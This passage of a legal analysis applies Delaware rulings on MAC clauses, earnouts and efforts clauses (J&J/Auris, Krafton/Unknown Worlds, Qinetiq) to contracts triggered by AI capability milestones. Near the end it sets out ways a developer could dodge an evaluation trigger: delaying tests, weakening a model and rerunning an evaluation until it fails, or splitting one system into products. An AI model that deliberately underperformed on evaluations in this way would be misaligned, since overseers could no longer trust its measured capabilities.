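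Kohlberg also argued that the seller could not force it to close, because the contract allowed this only if lenders had supplied the money they had promised for the purchase, and they had not. McCormick rejected this defence under the prevention doctrine, which stops a party from relying on an unmet condition when its own breach contributed to the failure. Kohlberg had promised its reasonable best efforts to obtain the loans. Instead, it prepared a financial model without DecoPac's input and ignored a new forecast based on actual sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It also asked the lenders to change the agreed terms.

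McCormick found that the financing was missing largely because Kohlberg had not moved towards a final loan agreement, so she excused the financing condition and ordered Kohlberg to complete the purchase. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court Orders Up Prevention Doctrine to Require Reluctant Buyer to Close* (2021) describes this use of the prevention doctrine as novel, because buyers who borrow heavily had almost always been able to rely on such a condition.

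The same argument could help the counterparty to an AI contract. Suppose a burden on the developer begins when independent testers certify a model, and the developer has promised to give them every model it trains. If it withholds its best one, it can't argue in its defence that the testers certified nothing. But the doctrine depends on a breach, so a developer that never promised to submit its models could withhold the best one without losing that defence.

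### How far the comparison extends to AI

MAC clauses protect a buyer against a loss that the parties hope to avoid, whereas a capability trigger often concerns an achievement that they expect and may be working towards. This weakens one reason for placing a heavy burden on the party that invokes the clause. A buyer that invokes a MAC clause upsets a sale that both sides had planned to complete, but a developer that truthfully declares AGI applies a term written for that event. The difference is smaller when the declaration would take away a licence on which the counterparty has built its business. Laster's decision also suggests that courts should not rely much on whether the parties expected an event if the contract doesn't mention expectations.

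The large loss that courts require under a material adverse change clause does not fit the 2019 definition of AGI well. That requirement comes from the word "material", which leaves the judge to decide how much harm is enough. The AGI definition already sets a threshold, because the system must outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. A court that demanded a much wider margin by analogy would be changing the threshold the parties agreed to.

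The duration requirement carries over more usefully to AI capability clauses. Models do not usually lose abilities over time, but a single impressive demonstration can mislead, just as a single quarter's earnings can. A court could reasonably want to see the model work reliably for months on many kinds of task, especially if the contract's definition requires it to be "highly autonomous".

AI capability is harder to measure than a company's finances. Lamb could compare Huntsman's quarterly accounts with those of the year before. Laster could express Akorn's problems as a share of its value, though he still had to use intuition to decide whether 21% was material. A judge in an AGI case would have to make a similar judgment about the threshold, with no agreed way to measure how close the model came to it.

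In Gilson and Schwartz's account, a MAC clause makes the seller try to avoid the event that triggers it, which is what the buyer wants. In a contract triggered by AI capability, the same incentive can also work against the counterparty. If the trigger burdens the developer, the contract discourages the developer from making progress in AI, which the counterparty was hoping for unless it wanted slower progress.

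A heavy burden of proof would probably deter false declarations. In the earlier example, a declaration was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 24%, so both true declarations (50%) and false ones (30%) were worthwhile. If a stricter court reduced those chances to 30% and 10%, only true declarations would still be worthwhile. If it reduced the chance for true declarations to 20%, even an honest developer would not make one.

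The same strictness makes it easier for a developer to deny reaching a milestone that would cost it money, because the counterparty then has to prove that the developer reached it. The developer in the earlier example would lose $20 billion by reporting and $30 billion if exposed, so it loses less on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Suppose the counterparty has an 80% chance of obtaining good evidence. If a court would accept that evidence nine times in ten, the chance of exposure is 72%, and the developer should report. A heavier burden of proof that reduced acceptance to six times in ten would lower the chance of exposure to 48%, and the developer would then lose less on average by staying silent.

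Copying the MAC rule would therefore put the burden of proof on the wrong party in the second case. A buyer who invokes a MAC clause usually knows less than the seller, but it can read the target's accounts, and Fresenius also had a right to investigate. A counterparty that suspects a hidden model may have no such records to read and no right to investigate.

In a footnote to his opinion, Laster wrote that he would have preferred the buyer to prove the decline and the seller to prove that an exception covered it. He cited, among other cases, an insurance decision in which the court made the policyholder prove one point, noting that the policyholder had better access to the facts. By that reasoning, a developer that declares a milestone should have to prove that it has reached it. If the counterparty produces credible evidence that the developer has reached a milestone, the developer should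 have to prove that it has not. The footnote did not affect the result in Akorn's case, and a court might not extend its reasoning to AI contracts, but this approach suits the parties' unequal access to information better than a heavy burden on whichever side invokes the clause.

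## How hard a party must try to reach a milestone

Parties to an earnout often argue about whether the buyer tried hard enough to reach a milestone. They often agree on whether it was reached, because the regulator either approved the product by the deadline or didn't. In a MAC case, by contrast, the court decides whether an event has happened.

The buyer may have good reason not to try to reach the milestone. After the sale it controls the staff, the budget and the timetable, and it owes the money if the work succeeds. Suppose it must pay the seller an earnout of $150 million if a regulator approves a device by December 31. Approval in January would cost the buyer $10 million in lost sales but save it the $150 million. Without the earnout, the buyer would want approval as soon as possible.

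Any developer that takes on a burden by reaching a threshold would be tempted to hold back. For example, a large AI company might buy a small lab and promise the founders $500 million if their model passes a named test within three years. Delaware courts do not ordinarily imply a duty to work towards an earnout, so the founders would need an efforts clause requiring the company to try to reach the milestone.

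### Whose efforts set the standard

A promise of "commercially reasonable efforts" means little unless the contract includes a standard to measure those efforts against. LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, describes two common kinds. An "inward-facing" clause requires the buyer to try as hard as it does for its own similar products, while an "outward-facing" clause requires it to try as hard as similar companies would in similar circumstances.

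An inward-facing clause usually favours the buyer, because a company that neglects its own projects may neglect the acquired one too. It can favour the seller if the buyer is an industry leader and the clause refers to the products the buyer cares about most. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein warn in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* that a buyer may be able to lower the standard by changing how it treats its other products. They suggest naming the products to be used for comparison.

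An outward-facing clause avoids that problem but needs comparable companies. Weinstein and colleagues note that, according to some Court of Chancery decisions, a drug developer may have none, because every drug's development is different. The same difficulty would probably arise with an AI developer, because few companies build the largest models and they rarely publish how much computing power each project receives. The acquired lab's founders could more easily compare their model's share of computing power with that of the buyer's main model, because a court could order the buyer to produce both figures.

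### What Johnson & Johnson promised

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) sells surgical instruments, and by the 2010s it saw surgical robots as a threat to that business. Hospitals that used the leading robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, also bought Intuitive's instruments. J&J's own robot, Verb, was behind schedule by late 2018. Auris, founded by one of Intuitive's co-founders, had two robots. Monarch guided a thin scope into the lungs, and iPlatform was a six-armed system for abdominal surgery that would compete with da Vinci.

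Auris feared that J&J would favour Verb, so it accepted an earnout only if J&J committed to Auris's robots. Under the February 2019 contract, J&J paid $3.4 billion at closing and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, two based on sales and eight on FDA clearance. The first was worth $400 million if the FDA cleared iPlatform for two abdominal procedures by the end of 2021. Five others that iPlatform could reach were worth $150 million each, with deadlines at the end of 2023.

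For the eight regulatory milestones, J&J promised the efforts it usually made for its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could identify only one comparable priority device, its orthopaedic surgery robot Velys. In deciding how much effort to make, J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of approval and expected profit. It also promised not to act in order to avoid an earnout payment, and not to let the cost of the payments influence its decisions.

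### The competition between iPlatform and Verb

Within days of closing, J&J launched Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb. Over 25 days, eight surgeons performed seven demanding procedures on each robot. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare a months-old prototype, which they held together with temporary fixes. iPlatform won, but the contest had set its development back. J&J had never put Velys through a contest that could end its development. The trial judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, held that Project Manhattan was enough by itself to break the efforts promise.

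J&J then decided to combine the two robots and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, although its forecast showed that combining them would cause a year's delay. When the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separately, the chief financial officer replied that the figures still assumed full payment of the milestones, and that the combination looked better "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". Gorsky approved the plan.

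J&J also dropped Auris's strategy of seeking clearance for simple operations first, and insisted on starting with a complex gastric bypass. In April 2020 it reduced the value of the milestones in its accounts to zero, which produced a gain of about $984 million. Two months later it stopped paying bonuses tied to the contract's milestones, and executives told Auris employees that those milestones had been "canceled". J&J shelved iPlatform at the end of 2021 without submitting it for FDA approval, and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

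Fortis Advisors sued J&J on behalf of Auris's former shareholders. In September 2024, after a ten-day trial, Vice Chancellor Will awarded them just over $1 billion. On appeal, J&J did not dispute most of her factual findings but argued that the ten factors, especially expected profit, allowed it to put other business aims ahead of the milestones.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument on January 12, 2026. LeGrow, who wrote the opinion, held that the factors let J&J choose among reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but not take steps that would predictably prevent iPlatform from reaching them, because that would leave the word "priority" with no effect. J&J also pointed to the $2.25 billion it had spent on the programme, but the trial court had found that much of this money went to Verb and other projects.

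Vice Chancellor Will found that J&J had made reasonable efforts towards one Monarch milestone that it missed. J&J had tried to persuade the FDA that a further clinical trial was unnecessary, but the FDA required the trial anyway and J&J lost time. She found the efforts reasonable because the plan would have brought the milestone closer if it had worked. An AI company that chose a promising training method and failed could make the same defence. It would have a weaker case if it moved the acquired lab's engineers to its main model and pointed to its total spending on AI as evidence of its efforts.

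### A milestone that named one regulatory route

The Supreme Court reversed Vice Chancellor Will on the first milestone, worth $400 million. The contract required "510(k) premarket notification", a route to clearance for a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA's De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no suitable equivalent, usually requires more data and a longer review.

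In August 2019, after the sale, the FDA told the companies that first-generation surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. It confirmed in January 2020 that De Novo was available. J&J's regulatory staff expected a delay of only about 60 days, and Auris had built a five-month margin into the schedule. Vice Chancellor Will concluded that the parties had not provided for this change in the contract. She filled the gap using the implied covenant of good faith, which required J&J to seek De Novo approval and treat that approval as meeting the milestone.

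LeGrow found no gap in the contract. The De Novo pathway already existed when the parties signed, yet they tied every regulatory milestone to 510(k) alone. The contract also let J&J adjust its efforts in response to "guidance or developments from the FDA", which showed that the parties had considered regulatory change.

The change was also foreseeable. In October 2018 the FDA warned Auris that the 510(k) route might be unavailable for iPlatform, and in November it publicly announced plans to modernise the route. Fortis answered that both sides had regarded 510(k) as the only logical route. After the announcement, the FDA had also told Auris that 510(k) would remain appropriate. LeGrow replied that this made the change unlikely, not unforeseeable. The parties could have written "or any successor or alternative pathway" into the contract but chose not to.

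The opinion relied partly on an older case, in which a business partner had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the federal licences that existed at the time. Regulators later created a new kind of mobile licence, and the court refused to extend the promise to it. Auris's claim was weaker because Auris could have named De Novo in its contract, while the parties in the older case could not have named a licence that didn't exist yet.

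J&J therefore owed nothing for the first milestone, but it still lost on the later ones. Once the FDA had approved iPlatform through De Novo for one use, J&J could have cited that approved version in 510(k) applications for further uses. Its promise to make efforts towards the later milestones thus required it to seek De Novo approval, even though that approval would not have triggered the first payment. *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and Crough) treats this as a warning to buyers that stop work after an early setback.

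The result was harsh for the sellers, who lost a $400 million milestone payment because of a change that J&J's own staff had thought manageable. Weinstein and colleagues suggest that the ruling may not apply to parties who had no warning of a change. That is possible, but the court asked what the parties could have anticipated, and sophisticated companies can anticipate many changes without being warned.

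### When a named benchmark is retired or saturated

Suppose the lab's founders earn their $500 million if the test's publisher certifies a score of 90%, but the publisher then replaces the test with a harder one. Under the reasoning in *Fortis*, a score of 95% on the new test would not count, even if every expert agreed it was the greater achievement. The founders would struggle to argue that the change was unforeseeable, because models passed the human score on SuperGLUE within two years of its publication, and ARC Prize revised its metrics for ARC-AGI-3 after launch.

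The contract's wording would determine whether the milestone could still be reached. If the contract required only a score of 90% on a stated version of the test, anyone with a saved copy could still run it. If it required the publisher's certificate, nobody could meet the condition once the publisher stopped issuing certificates. If reaching the milestone would impose a burden on the developer, the end of certification would let the developer avoid that burden however capable its models became.

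A saturated benchmark, one that nearly every new model passes, causes the opposite problem. A score may trigger the clause even though it no longer shows the ability the parties cared about, perhaps because the questions have leaked into training data. A court that refused to substitute De Novo for 510(k) would probably not raise a pass mark from 90% to 98%.

The implied covenant has more force when the contract gives one party discretion, such as letting a developer's board declare AGI or choose a replacement benchmark. LeGrow explained that the party must use that discretion reasonably and in good faith, and cited an earlier decision that applied this rule to discretion over whether a condition has occurred. The 510(k) requirement gave J&J no such discretion. The covenant may therefore help a counterparty more when a vague milestone is left to the board than when a precise milestone has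 become obsolete.

That help has limits. In another case the opinion discusses, the drug company Glaxo owed royalties until the last valid claim in certain patents expired, and the contract did not count disclaimed claims. Glaxo disclaimed a key patent to end the royalties, and the Supreme Court refused to use the implied covenant against it. If a contract says that a withdrawn test no longer counts, a developer that publishes its own benchmark could try withdrawing it to escape the milestone, unless the developer has promised not to avoid the milestone on purpose.

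### A false assurance before signing

Fortis also won damages for a statement Gorsky made during the negotiations. One milestone paid $100 million if, by the end of 2022, the FDA cleared Monarch for destroying diseased soft tissue. On January 24, 2019, Gorsky told Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, that success was so certain that J&J considered the money an "effective up front" payment.

The milestone depended on a J&J catheter that the FDA had not yet approved for use in the lungs. In December 2018 a patient had died in J&J's study of that use, and the FDA had opened an inspection that threatened a long delay. J&J's deal team learned of this ten days before Gorsky's call, but Auris did not learn of it until after the sale closed.

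J&J argued that it had believed what Gorsky said, since its internal analysis still gave the milestone an 85% chance. LeGrow upheld the finding of fraud because J&J had at least shown reckless indifference to whether the statement was true. Silence alone would not have amounted to active concealment, but Gorsky had given an assurance that left Auris no reason to ask questions. The trial court dismissed vaguer boasts, such as J&J's talk of a "global candy store" of resources, as sales talk.

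This is stricter than the Restatement's rule for the architect, which protects an honest judgment even if it is unreasonable. A developer might sincerely expect its next model to reach a milestone and persuade an investor to accept a payment that depends on the milestone. If the developer called success practically certain while hiding a failed training run, the investor might still have a fraud claim despite the developer's sincere optimism, apart from any penalties under securities law.

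J&J also relied on a clause that limited most claims after closing to the contract's own compensation procedure. The clause made an exception for fraud in the statements written into the contract, which did not include Gorsky's assurance. The court held that the clause still did not block the claim, because under Delaware law a party gives up claims over statements outside the contract only by clearly promising that it did not rely on them. Auris had made no such promise about J&J's statements, although J&J had made one about Auris's.

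After the appeal, the Court of Chancery entered a final judgment of about $811 million on January 26, 2026, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis. The later milestones accounted for $600 million of it and the fraud for about $61 million. Interest presumably made up most or all of the rest.

### Two abandoned drugs

Two other Delaware cases concern buyers that stopped developing a drug, with opposite results. In the first, *Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion* (2024), Alexion bought the biotechnology company Syntimmune in 2018. According to Vice Chancellor Zurn, Alexion paid $400 million upfront and promised $800 million more across eight milestones.

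Alexion later paused its clinical trial of Syntimmune's drug. Goodwin (2025) reports that people inside the company, and a consultant hired to evaluate the programme, thought there was enough evidence to continue. Alexion did not restart dosing. It lowered the estimated chance of success for two diseases in its internal models from 30% and 34% to 10% each, and ended the programme in December 2021. Zurn found in September 2024 that Alexion had broken its promise to use commercially reasonable efforts.

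Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics in 2010 and promised earnouts of up to $400 million, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” in Earn-Out Provisions*. Both sides hoped Ception's drug would treat a form of asthma and an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus, but Cephalon and its later owner, Teva, gave up on the second use. In *Himawan v. Cephalon* (2024), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock held that the two companies had met their obligations.

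Both contracts compared the buyer's efforts with those of other companies. Alexion's measured its efforts against what biopharmaceutical companies of similar size typically did for similar products, so Alexion could not easily justify stopping by pointing to its own circumstances, such as the savings expected from its 2021 takeover by AstraZeneca. Cephalon's definition, discussed in Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on the Meaning of “Commercially Reasonable Efforts”* (2024), referred to the efforts of a company with similar resources and expertise, and took account of the cost of the work. That wording gives a buyer more room to consider whether the project still makes business sense.

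The companies also had different evidence. Alexion's own files contained advice that the programme deserved to continue, while Cephalon and Teva could point to a trial in which the drug reduced the cells involved in the oesophageal disease but relieved symptoms no better than a placebo. An AI company that ended an acquired lab's project would be safer with poor test results than with a memo from its own researchers recommending another training run.

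The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the *Cephalon* decision in January 2025 (Price, 2025, *Del. Justices Reject Investor Suit Over Dropped Drug Prospect*). The *Alexion* court awarded about $180 million in damages in June 2025. The parties were still in court in May 2026, when *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Zurn, 2026) addressed remaining claims about drug materials that came with the purchase.

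### What a missed milestone costs

A seller who proves a breach may not receive the full milestone payment, because even a diligent buyer might have failed to reach the milestone. In *Fortis*, the court multiplied each payment by the chance of success the parties had estimated at the time of the merger. The later iPlatform milestones totalled $750 million and had an estimated 80% chance of success, which gives $600 million. The court in *Alexion* also weighted the payments by probability. According to Quinn Emanuel (2025), the sellers' law firm, the court wanted to avoid "windfalls for some promises and goose eggs for others".

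This method is fair to a buyer whose project might have failed anyway, but it can make breaching cheaper than continuing when the project has gone better than expected. Suppose the parties gave the lab's $500 million milestone a 40% chance at signing, and the chance has since risen to 90%. If the buyer continues, it will pay $450 million on average. If it stops and loses in court, damages based on the original estimate are only $200 million. Using the odds at the time of the breach would raise damages to $450 million, but the buyer would still save money on average if the founders had only a 60% chance of proving the breach.

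The *Fortis* court could use the estimates made at signing because it found that the change of regulatory route had barely altered iPlatform's prospects. In AI, a forecast made three years earlier may be badly out of date, and the best evidence of the new odds would probably be the developer's unpublished test results.

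## When a party avoids a milestone on purpose

Some contracts forbid a party from acting with the aim of missing a milestone, but do not require it to try to reach the milestone. A court therefore has to find out why the party acted as it did.

Suppose the AI company that promised its acquired lab's founders $500 million for reaching a milestone moves half of the lab's computers to its main model, and the founders then miss their deadline. The company may have moved the computers because they would earn more there, knowing that the lab would suffer, or because it wanted the founders to miss the deadline. In a third case, the company moves no computers but neglects to replace the lab's ageing machines. An efforts clause might make the company liable in all three cases, depending on the standard the clause set. The company breaks a promise not to avoid the milestone on purpose only if it wanted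 the founders to miss it.

### Knowing and intending

The leading Delaware case on such a promise concerns Cyveillance, a company that searched the internet for threats to its clients. Qinetiq, a defence contractor, bought it in 2009 for $40 million and promised an earnout of up to $40 million more if Cyveillance's products brought in enough revenue over two years. *Corrected Opening Brief of Appellant Lazard Technology Partners LLC* (Bonkowski, Lane and Worcester, 2014) gives the sellers' side. The earnout started at $30 million of revenue and Cyveillance reached $27.2 million, so the sellers received nothing. Qinetiq itself generated only $71,406 of revenue toward the earnout.

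Qinetiq had promised not to divert or defer revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting" the earnout. The sellers argued that Qinetiq had stalled sales knowing they would lose the payment as a result, and that this knowledge was enough to breach the promise. They added that Qinetiq had told its parent company, once before the merger and twice during the earnout period, to expect no payment. The trial judge was not persuaded that a wish to avoid the earnout had motivated any of Qinetiq's decisions.

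In *Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. Qinetiq North America Operations LLC*, Chief Justice Strine (2015) upheld that decision for the Delaware Supreme Court. He noted that modern criminal law distinguishes intending a result from knowing that it will follow, and he applied the same distinction to the contract. Avoiding the earnout had to be at least part of Qinetiq's motive, though not necessarily all of it.

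Suppose postponing a product launch would save a buyer $20 million in marketing costs and $100 million in earnout payments. The buyer's accounts would look the same whatever its reasons for postponing, but it breaks a promise like Qinetiq's if the earnout savings are one of them, even though the marketing savings are real. It keeps the promise if it postpones only for the marketing savings, even if its finance staff have told it about the $100 million.

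The sellers also asked the court to use the implied covenant of good faith to impose a wider duty. Strine refused because they had tried to negotiate one and failed. Qinetiq had rejected their requests that it provide enough capital and staff to reach the earnout, bid for new contracts as Cyveillance had done before, and not divert any business elsewhere. Strine thought the trial judge had been "very generous" in assuming that the covenant applied to the earnout at all. If a counterparty asks an AI developer for a duty to test its models but settles for a promise about intent, its rejected draft may be used as evidence against it if it later asks a court to imply that duty.

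### Diverting business to a sister company

An implied covenant claim did better a year earlier in *American Capital v. LPL*. According to CMM LLP, LPL Financial bought Concord Capital Partners in April 2011. The sellers later made two complaints about the part of the price that depended on Concord's results.

The sellers claimed that LPL had not adapted its computer systems in the way Concord needed to meet its targets. The court dismissed this claim, as National Law Review reports. The sellers also claimed that LPL had diverted opportunities from Concord to a different subsidiary. Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Allows Claims for Breach of Implied Good Faith Covenant* (2014) explains that this claim survived LPL's motion to dismiss, which let the sellers try to prove it. According to JD Supra's summary of the rule, a buyer must not divert revenue in a way that depresses the payment, but need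 not maximise revenue unless the contract requires it.

Although the two decisions had different results, both left the buyer free to do little for the earnout, but not to sabotage it. Qinetiq's contract already dealt with diversion, so the implied covenant added little or nothing. *American Capital* is more useful to a counterparty whose contract doesn't address avoidance. It could help if a developer moved its best model to a sister company whose models didn't count towards the milestone, but probably not if the developer merely failed to build software that the model needed to take the test.

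### Krafton's plan to take over a game studio

In October 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earnout of up to $250 million. Under the formula set out in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton owed nothing until the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, then $3.12 for each further dollar up to the cap. The contract counted revenue from the studio's best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline the sellers could extend by six months.

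Above the threshold, each dollar of sales therefore cost Krafton $2.12 more than it brought in, until revenue reached about $150 million. If a successful game came out after the deadline, Krafton would keep the revenue and owe nothing on it.

The sellers had negotiated protection against this. The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of its operations, including game launches, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as an "intentional act of dishonesty". It also promised not to take actions whose "primary business purpose" was to deprive the sellers of the earnout.

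By May 2025 the studio planned to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* on August 14 and improve it with players' feedback, as it had done with earlier games. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case, although it valued the studio at only about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". Some Krafton executives began to say the game wasn't ready, though its own creative director favoured releasing it that year. Another Krafton employee told a colleague he was starting to think people were inventing excuses not to pay.

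On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that if the company dismissed the three for cause, it would probably still owe the earnout and might face a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.

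Kim also had ChatGPT draft a strategy in case there was no deal. It advised Krafton to present the dispute to fans as one about quality, lock down the studio's access to Steam, the main online store for its games, and prepare materials for a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's website falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to return to lead the game, and cut off the studio's control of Steam. On June 27, with negotiations stalled, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date."

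Krafton dismissed all three on July 1. Its new board for the studio resolved that *Subnautica 2* could not come out without the board's approval.

### The reasons Krafton gave in court

In the dismissal letters, Krafton gave one reason, which was that the three intended to release the game too early. After Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of the sellers, Krafton dropped that reason and argued that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had copied large amounts of company data.

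Will, who had also tried the Johnson & Johnson case, rejected both arguments. The founders had stepped back from making games, but Krafton knew this and had supported it. They had cut their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000, and Krafton's finance staff had processed the change. Will found that the copying was wrong and that the founders alone had taken about 172,000 files. But she also found that the three had copied the data to protect the studio's work from a takeover, not to deceive anyone, and that they had kept it confidential and returned it.

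Krafton was also constrained by the "mend-the-hold" doctrine, under which a party that gave one reason for its action cannot switch during a lawsuit to another that it already knew about. Krafton therefore could not rely on the founders' reduced roles. It could still raise the copying, which it discovered only after the dismissals, but it had to prove that it would have dismissed the three for that alone. Kim's messages about the earnout made this hard to believe, and Will concluded that Krafton "went searching for a pretext".

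The judge did not decide whether avoiding the earnout was Krafton's primary purpose, and left that question and any damages to a second phase of the case. The sellers could win the first phase without meeting the kind of test that defeated Cyveillance's sellers, because Krafton had broken specific promises about dismissal and control. The evidence of motive mattered because it discredited Krafton's excuses. In the second phase, the sellers would have needed to show that avoiding the earnout was Krafton's primary purpose, which is harder than showing that it was part of the motive.

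### Reinstatement and 258 more days

On March 16, 2026, Will reinstated Gill as chief executive, with authority over the launch. She did not reinstate the founders, because the contract required only one of the three to be in place for the sellers to keep control. She ordered Krafton to restore Gill's access to Steam and forbade it to use the studio's board to obstruct his decisions about the launch.

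She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and her decision. The deadline moved from December 31, 2025, to September 15, 2026, and the sellers kept their option to add six months.

Extending the deadline lets a court rely less on estimated probabilities than the court did in setting the Johnson & Johnson damages. *Subnautica 2* could still go on sale, so its actual revenue could help determine what Krafton owed. But the extension has to fit how the contract measures the milestone. Krafton's contract counted only complete calendar quarters, so under a September 15 deadline the last quarter to count would apparently have ended on June 30.

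In *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger describe the added time as a further cost of breaching the contract. That cost may be small if the buyer only pays what it would have owed anyway, some months later. It could be larger in AI, because a lab that would have narrowly missed a benchmark in December might pass it easily with 258 more days and a newer model. But an extension would be worth little if the lab's researchers had left or the publisher had withdrawn the test.

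*Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the two sides kept fighting over the game's release after the ruling. The early version came out in May 2026 and sold more than four million copies. On July 1, Krafton disclosed that the parties had settled and that the sellers' representative had withdrawn the lawsuit, but it did not give the terms, according to *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026).

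Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, citing Bloomberg, that Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to the studio's entire staff in three annual instalments, and that Gill left the company. 楊 (2026) puts the total at the original $250 million in *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕*, but Krafton's disclosure doesn't include that figure. The settlement ended all the legal proceedings, so no court will rule on the damages or Krafton's primary purpose, and neither side will appeal.

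### Three ways to miss an AI milestone

Suppose a developer must pay a counterparty $500 million if a model it releases scores 90% on a named evaluation by December 31. The developer has promised not to take any action intended to avoid the payment.

The developer might schedule the evaluation for November and then postpone it to January, and a fault in the testing software would be a good reason to do so. The counterparty would look for a private trial run in October in which the model scored 93%, and would ask whether the developer had postponed its other tests as well. If the engineers needed two days to fix the fault and the finance department chose a two-month delay, the developer would have to explain the difference. If it blamed the software at the time, a court might apply the mend-the-hold doctrine and stop it from later citing a safety concern it already knew about. A developer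 that never scheduled the evaluation would be harder to challenge, because it could argue that doing nothing is not an "action".

The developer could also release a weaker version of the model that scores 89%. It would have a strong defence if the score fell because it had removed the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Under *Lazard*, this would be true even if the developer knew the change would bring the score below 90%. The defence would look much weaker if the safety team had already approved the full version, or if engineers had repeatedly weakened the model and rerun the named evaluation until it failed. A court would also want to know whether the developer was selling the full version through another company.

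Finally, the developer could split one system into separate products for coding, research and office work, none of which can pass the whole evaluation. There could be an ordinary business reason for this, since smaller specialised models can be cheaper to run. That reason would not apply if all three products ran on the same large model, with filters blocking each from doing the others' tasks. It would also be suspicious if the developer planned to recombine the products in January, or if its lawyers rather than its product managers had decided where to divide them. The split would then resemble the diversion alleged in *American Capital*, because the developer would keep the full capability in a form the contract did not count.

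### Why internal messages matter

An outsider could see the delay, the weaker model or the separate products without knowing the reason for them. Internal messages can show the reason, especially if they were written before the decision. A forecast that mentions the payment proves little by itself. Qinetiq's forecasts that no earnout would be paid, for example, did not persuade the court. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when a chief executive asks how to cancel a payment and changes the company's plans within days.

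Conversations with chatbots can be part of this record. Dhanawade and colleagues warn that these conversations may lack the legal protection given to confidential discussions with a lawyer, so the other side may be able to obtain them. Deleting them can make a party's position worse. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, and Dhanawade and colleagues thought the deletion might feature prominently in the second phase.

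A more careful company would leave less evidence, and damages that only equal the missed payment do little to deter a breach that is hard to prove. Krafton's sellers had some protection because Krafton could not stop the launch without openly taking away their control of the studio. A counterparty with the right to run the evaluation itself on a fixed date would have similar protection, since it could show that the developer had refused access without proving the developer's motive.

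## Who determines that the milestone has been reached

Even if the counterparty can run the evaluation itself, someone still has to decide whether the result meets the contract's definition of the milestone. The parties can leave that decision to the developer's board, require the counterparty's consent as well, appoint an outside panel, or rely on a court. The table shows what usually applies when the contract has no special terms.

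| | Who can start the process | Who has to prove what | What the decider sees | How far a court reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board alone | The board | A counterparty that objects must prove bad faith or a wrong reading of the contract | Whatever the developer's staff show it | Checks the board's honesty on the facts, and reads the contract afresh |
| Board with the counterparty's consent | The board | The developer must usually prove that a refusal was unreasonable | The counterparty sees what the developer gives it | Asks whether the refusal was reasonable |
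| Outside panel | Whoever the contract names | Depends on the contract | What the contract allows | Rarely disturbs an expert's facts but reads the contract afresh; rarely disturbs an arbitrator on either |
| Court | Either party, once there is a real dispute | Usually the party relying on the milestone | Documents and witnesses that it can compel both sides to produce | A higher court reconsiders the law and mostly accepts the facts |

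If the board decides whether the milestone has been reached, with or without a consent requirement, the counterparty can't submit the question to it. A developer that would rather not declare the milestone can therefore avoid a decision by never raising the matter.

### Sole discretion and reasonable discretion

The Johnson & Johnson opinion required a party to use its discretion reasonably as well as in good faith, but Delaware courts do not always mention reasonableness. In *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc*, Traynor (2023) cites a decision that mentions only good faith when discussing a party that judges whether a condition has occurred. If a board reads only the marketing department's summary of the tests and sincerely concludes that a model is human-level, it has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

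Drafters can choose the standard by which a court reviews the board's decision. If the board has "reasonable discretion", a court can ask whether a sensible board could have reached the same conclusion on the same evidence. "Sole discretion" is meant to prevent that inquiry and largely does. In *Miller v. HCP* (2018), investors who controlled a company's board and had first claim on the proceeds sold the company without looking widely for a better price. The contract gave the board sole discretion over how to sell, and the Court of Chancery refused to imply a duty to hold an open sale. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, but added that sole discretion did not release the board from the implied covenant of good faith.

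A contract can also require only that the determination be made in good faith. In *DV Realty v. Policemen's Annuity* (2013), investors could remove a property partnership's manager if they determined in good faith that the partnership needed it. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the removal, and would have rejected it only if the decision was so unreasonable that nothing but bad faith could explain it. Under that test, a board could not have declared GPT-2, a 2019 model with very limited abilities, to be AGI. It could probably have declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because informed people disagreed about whether it was.

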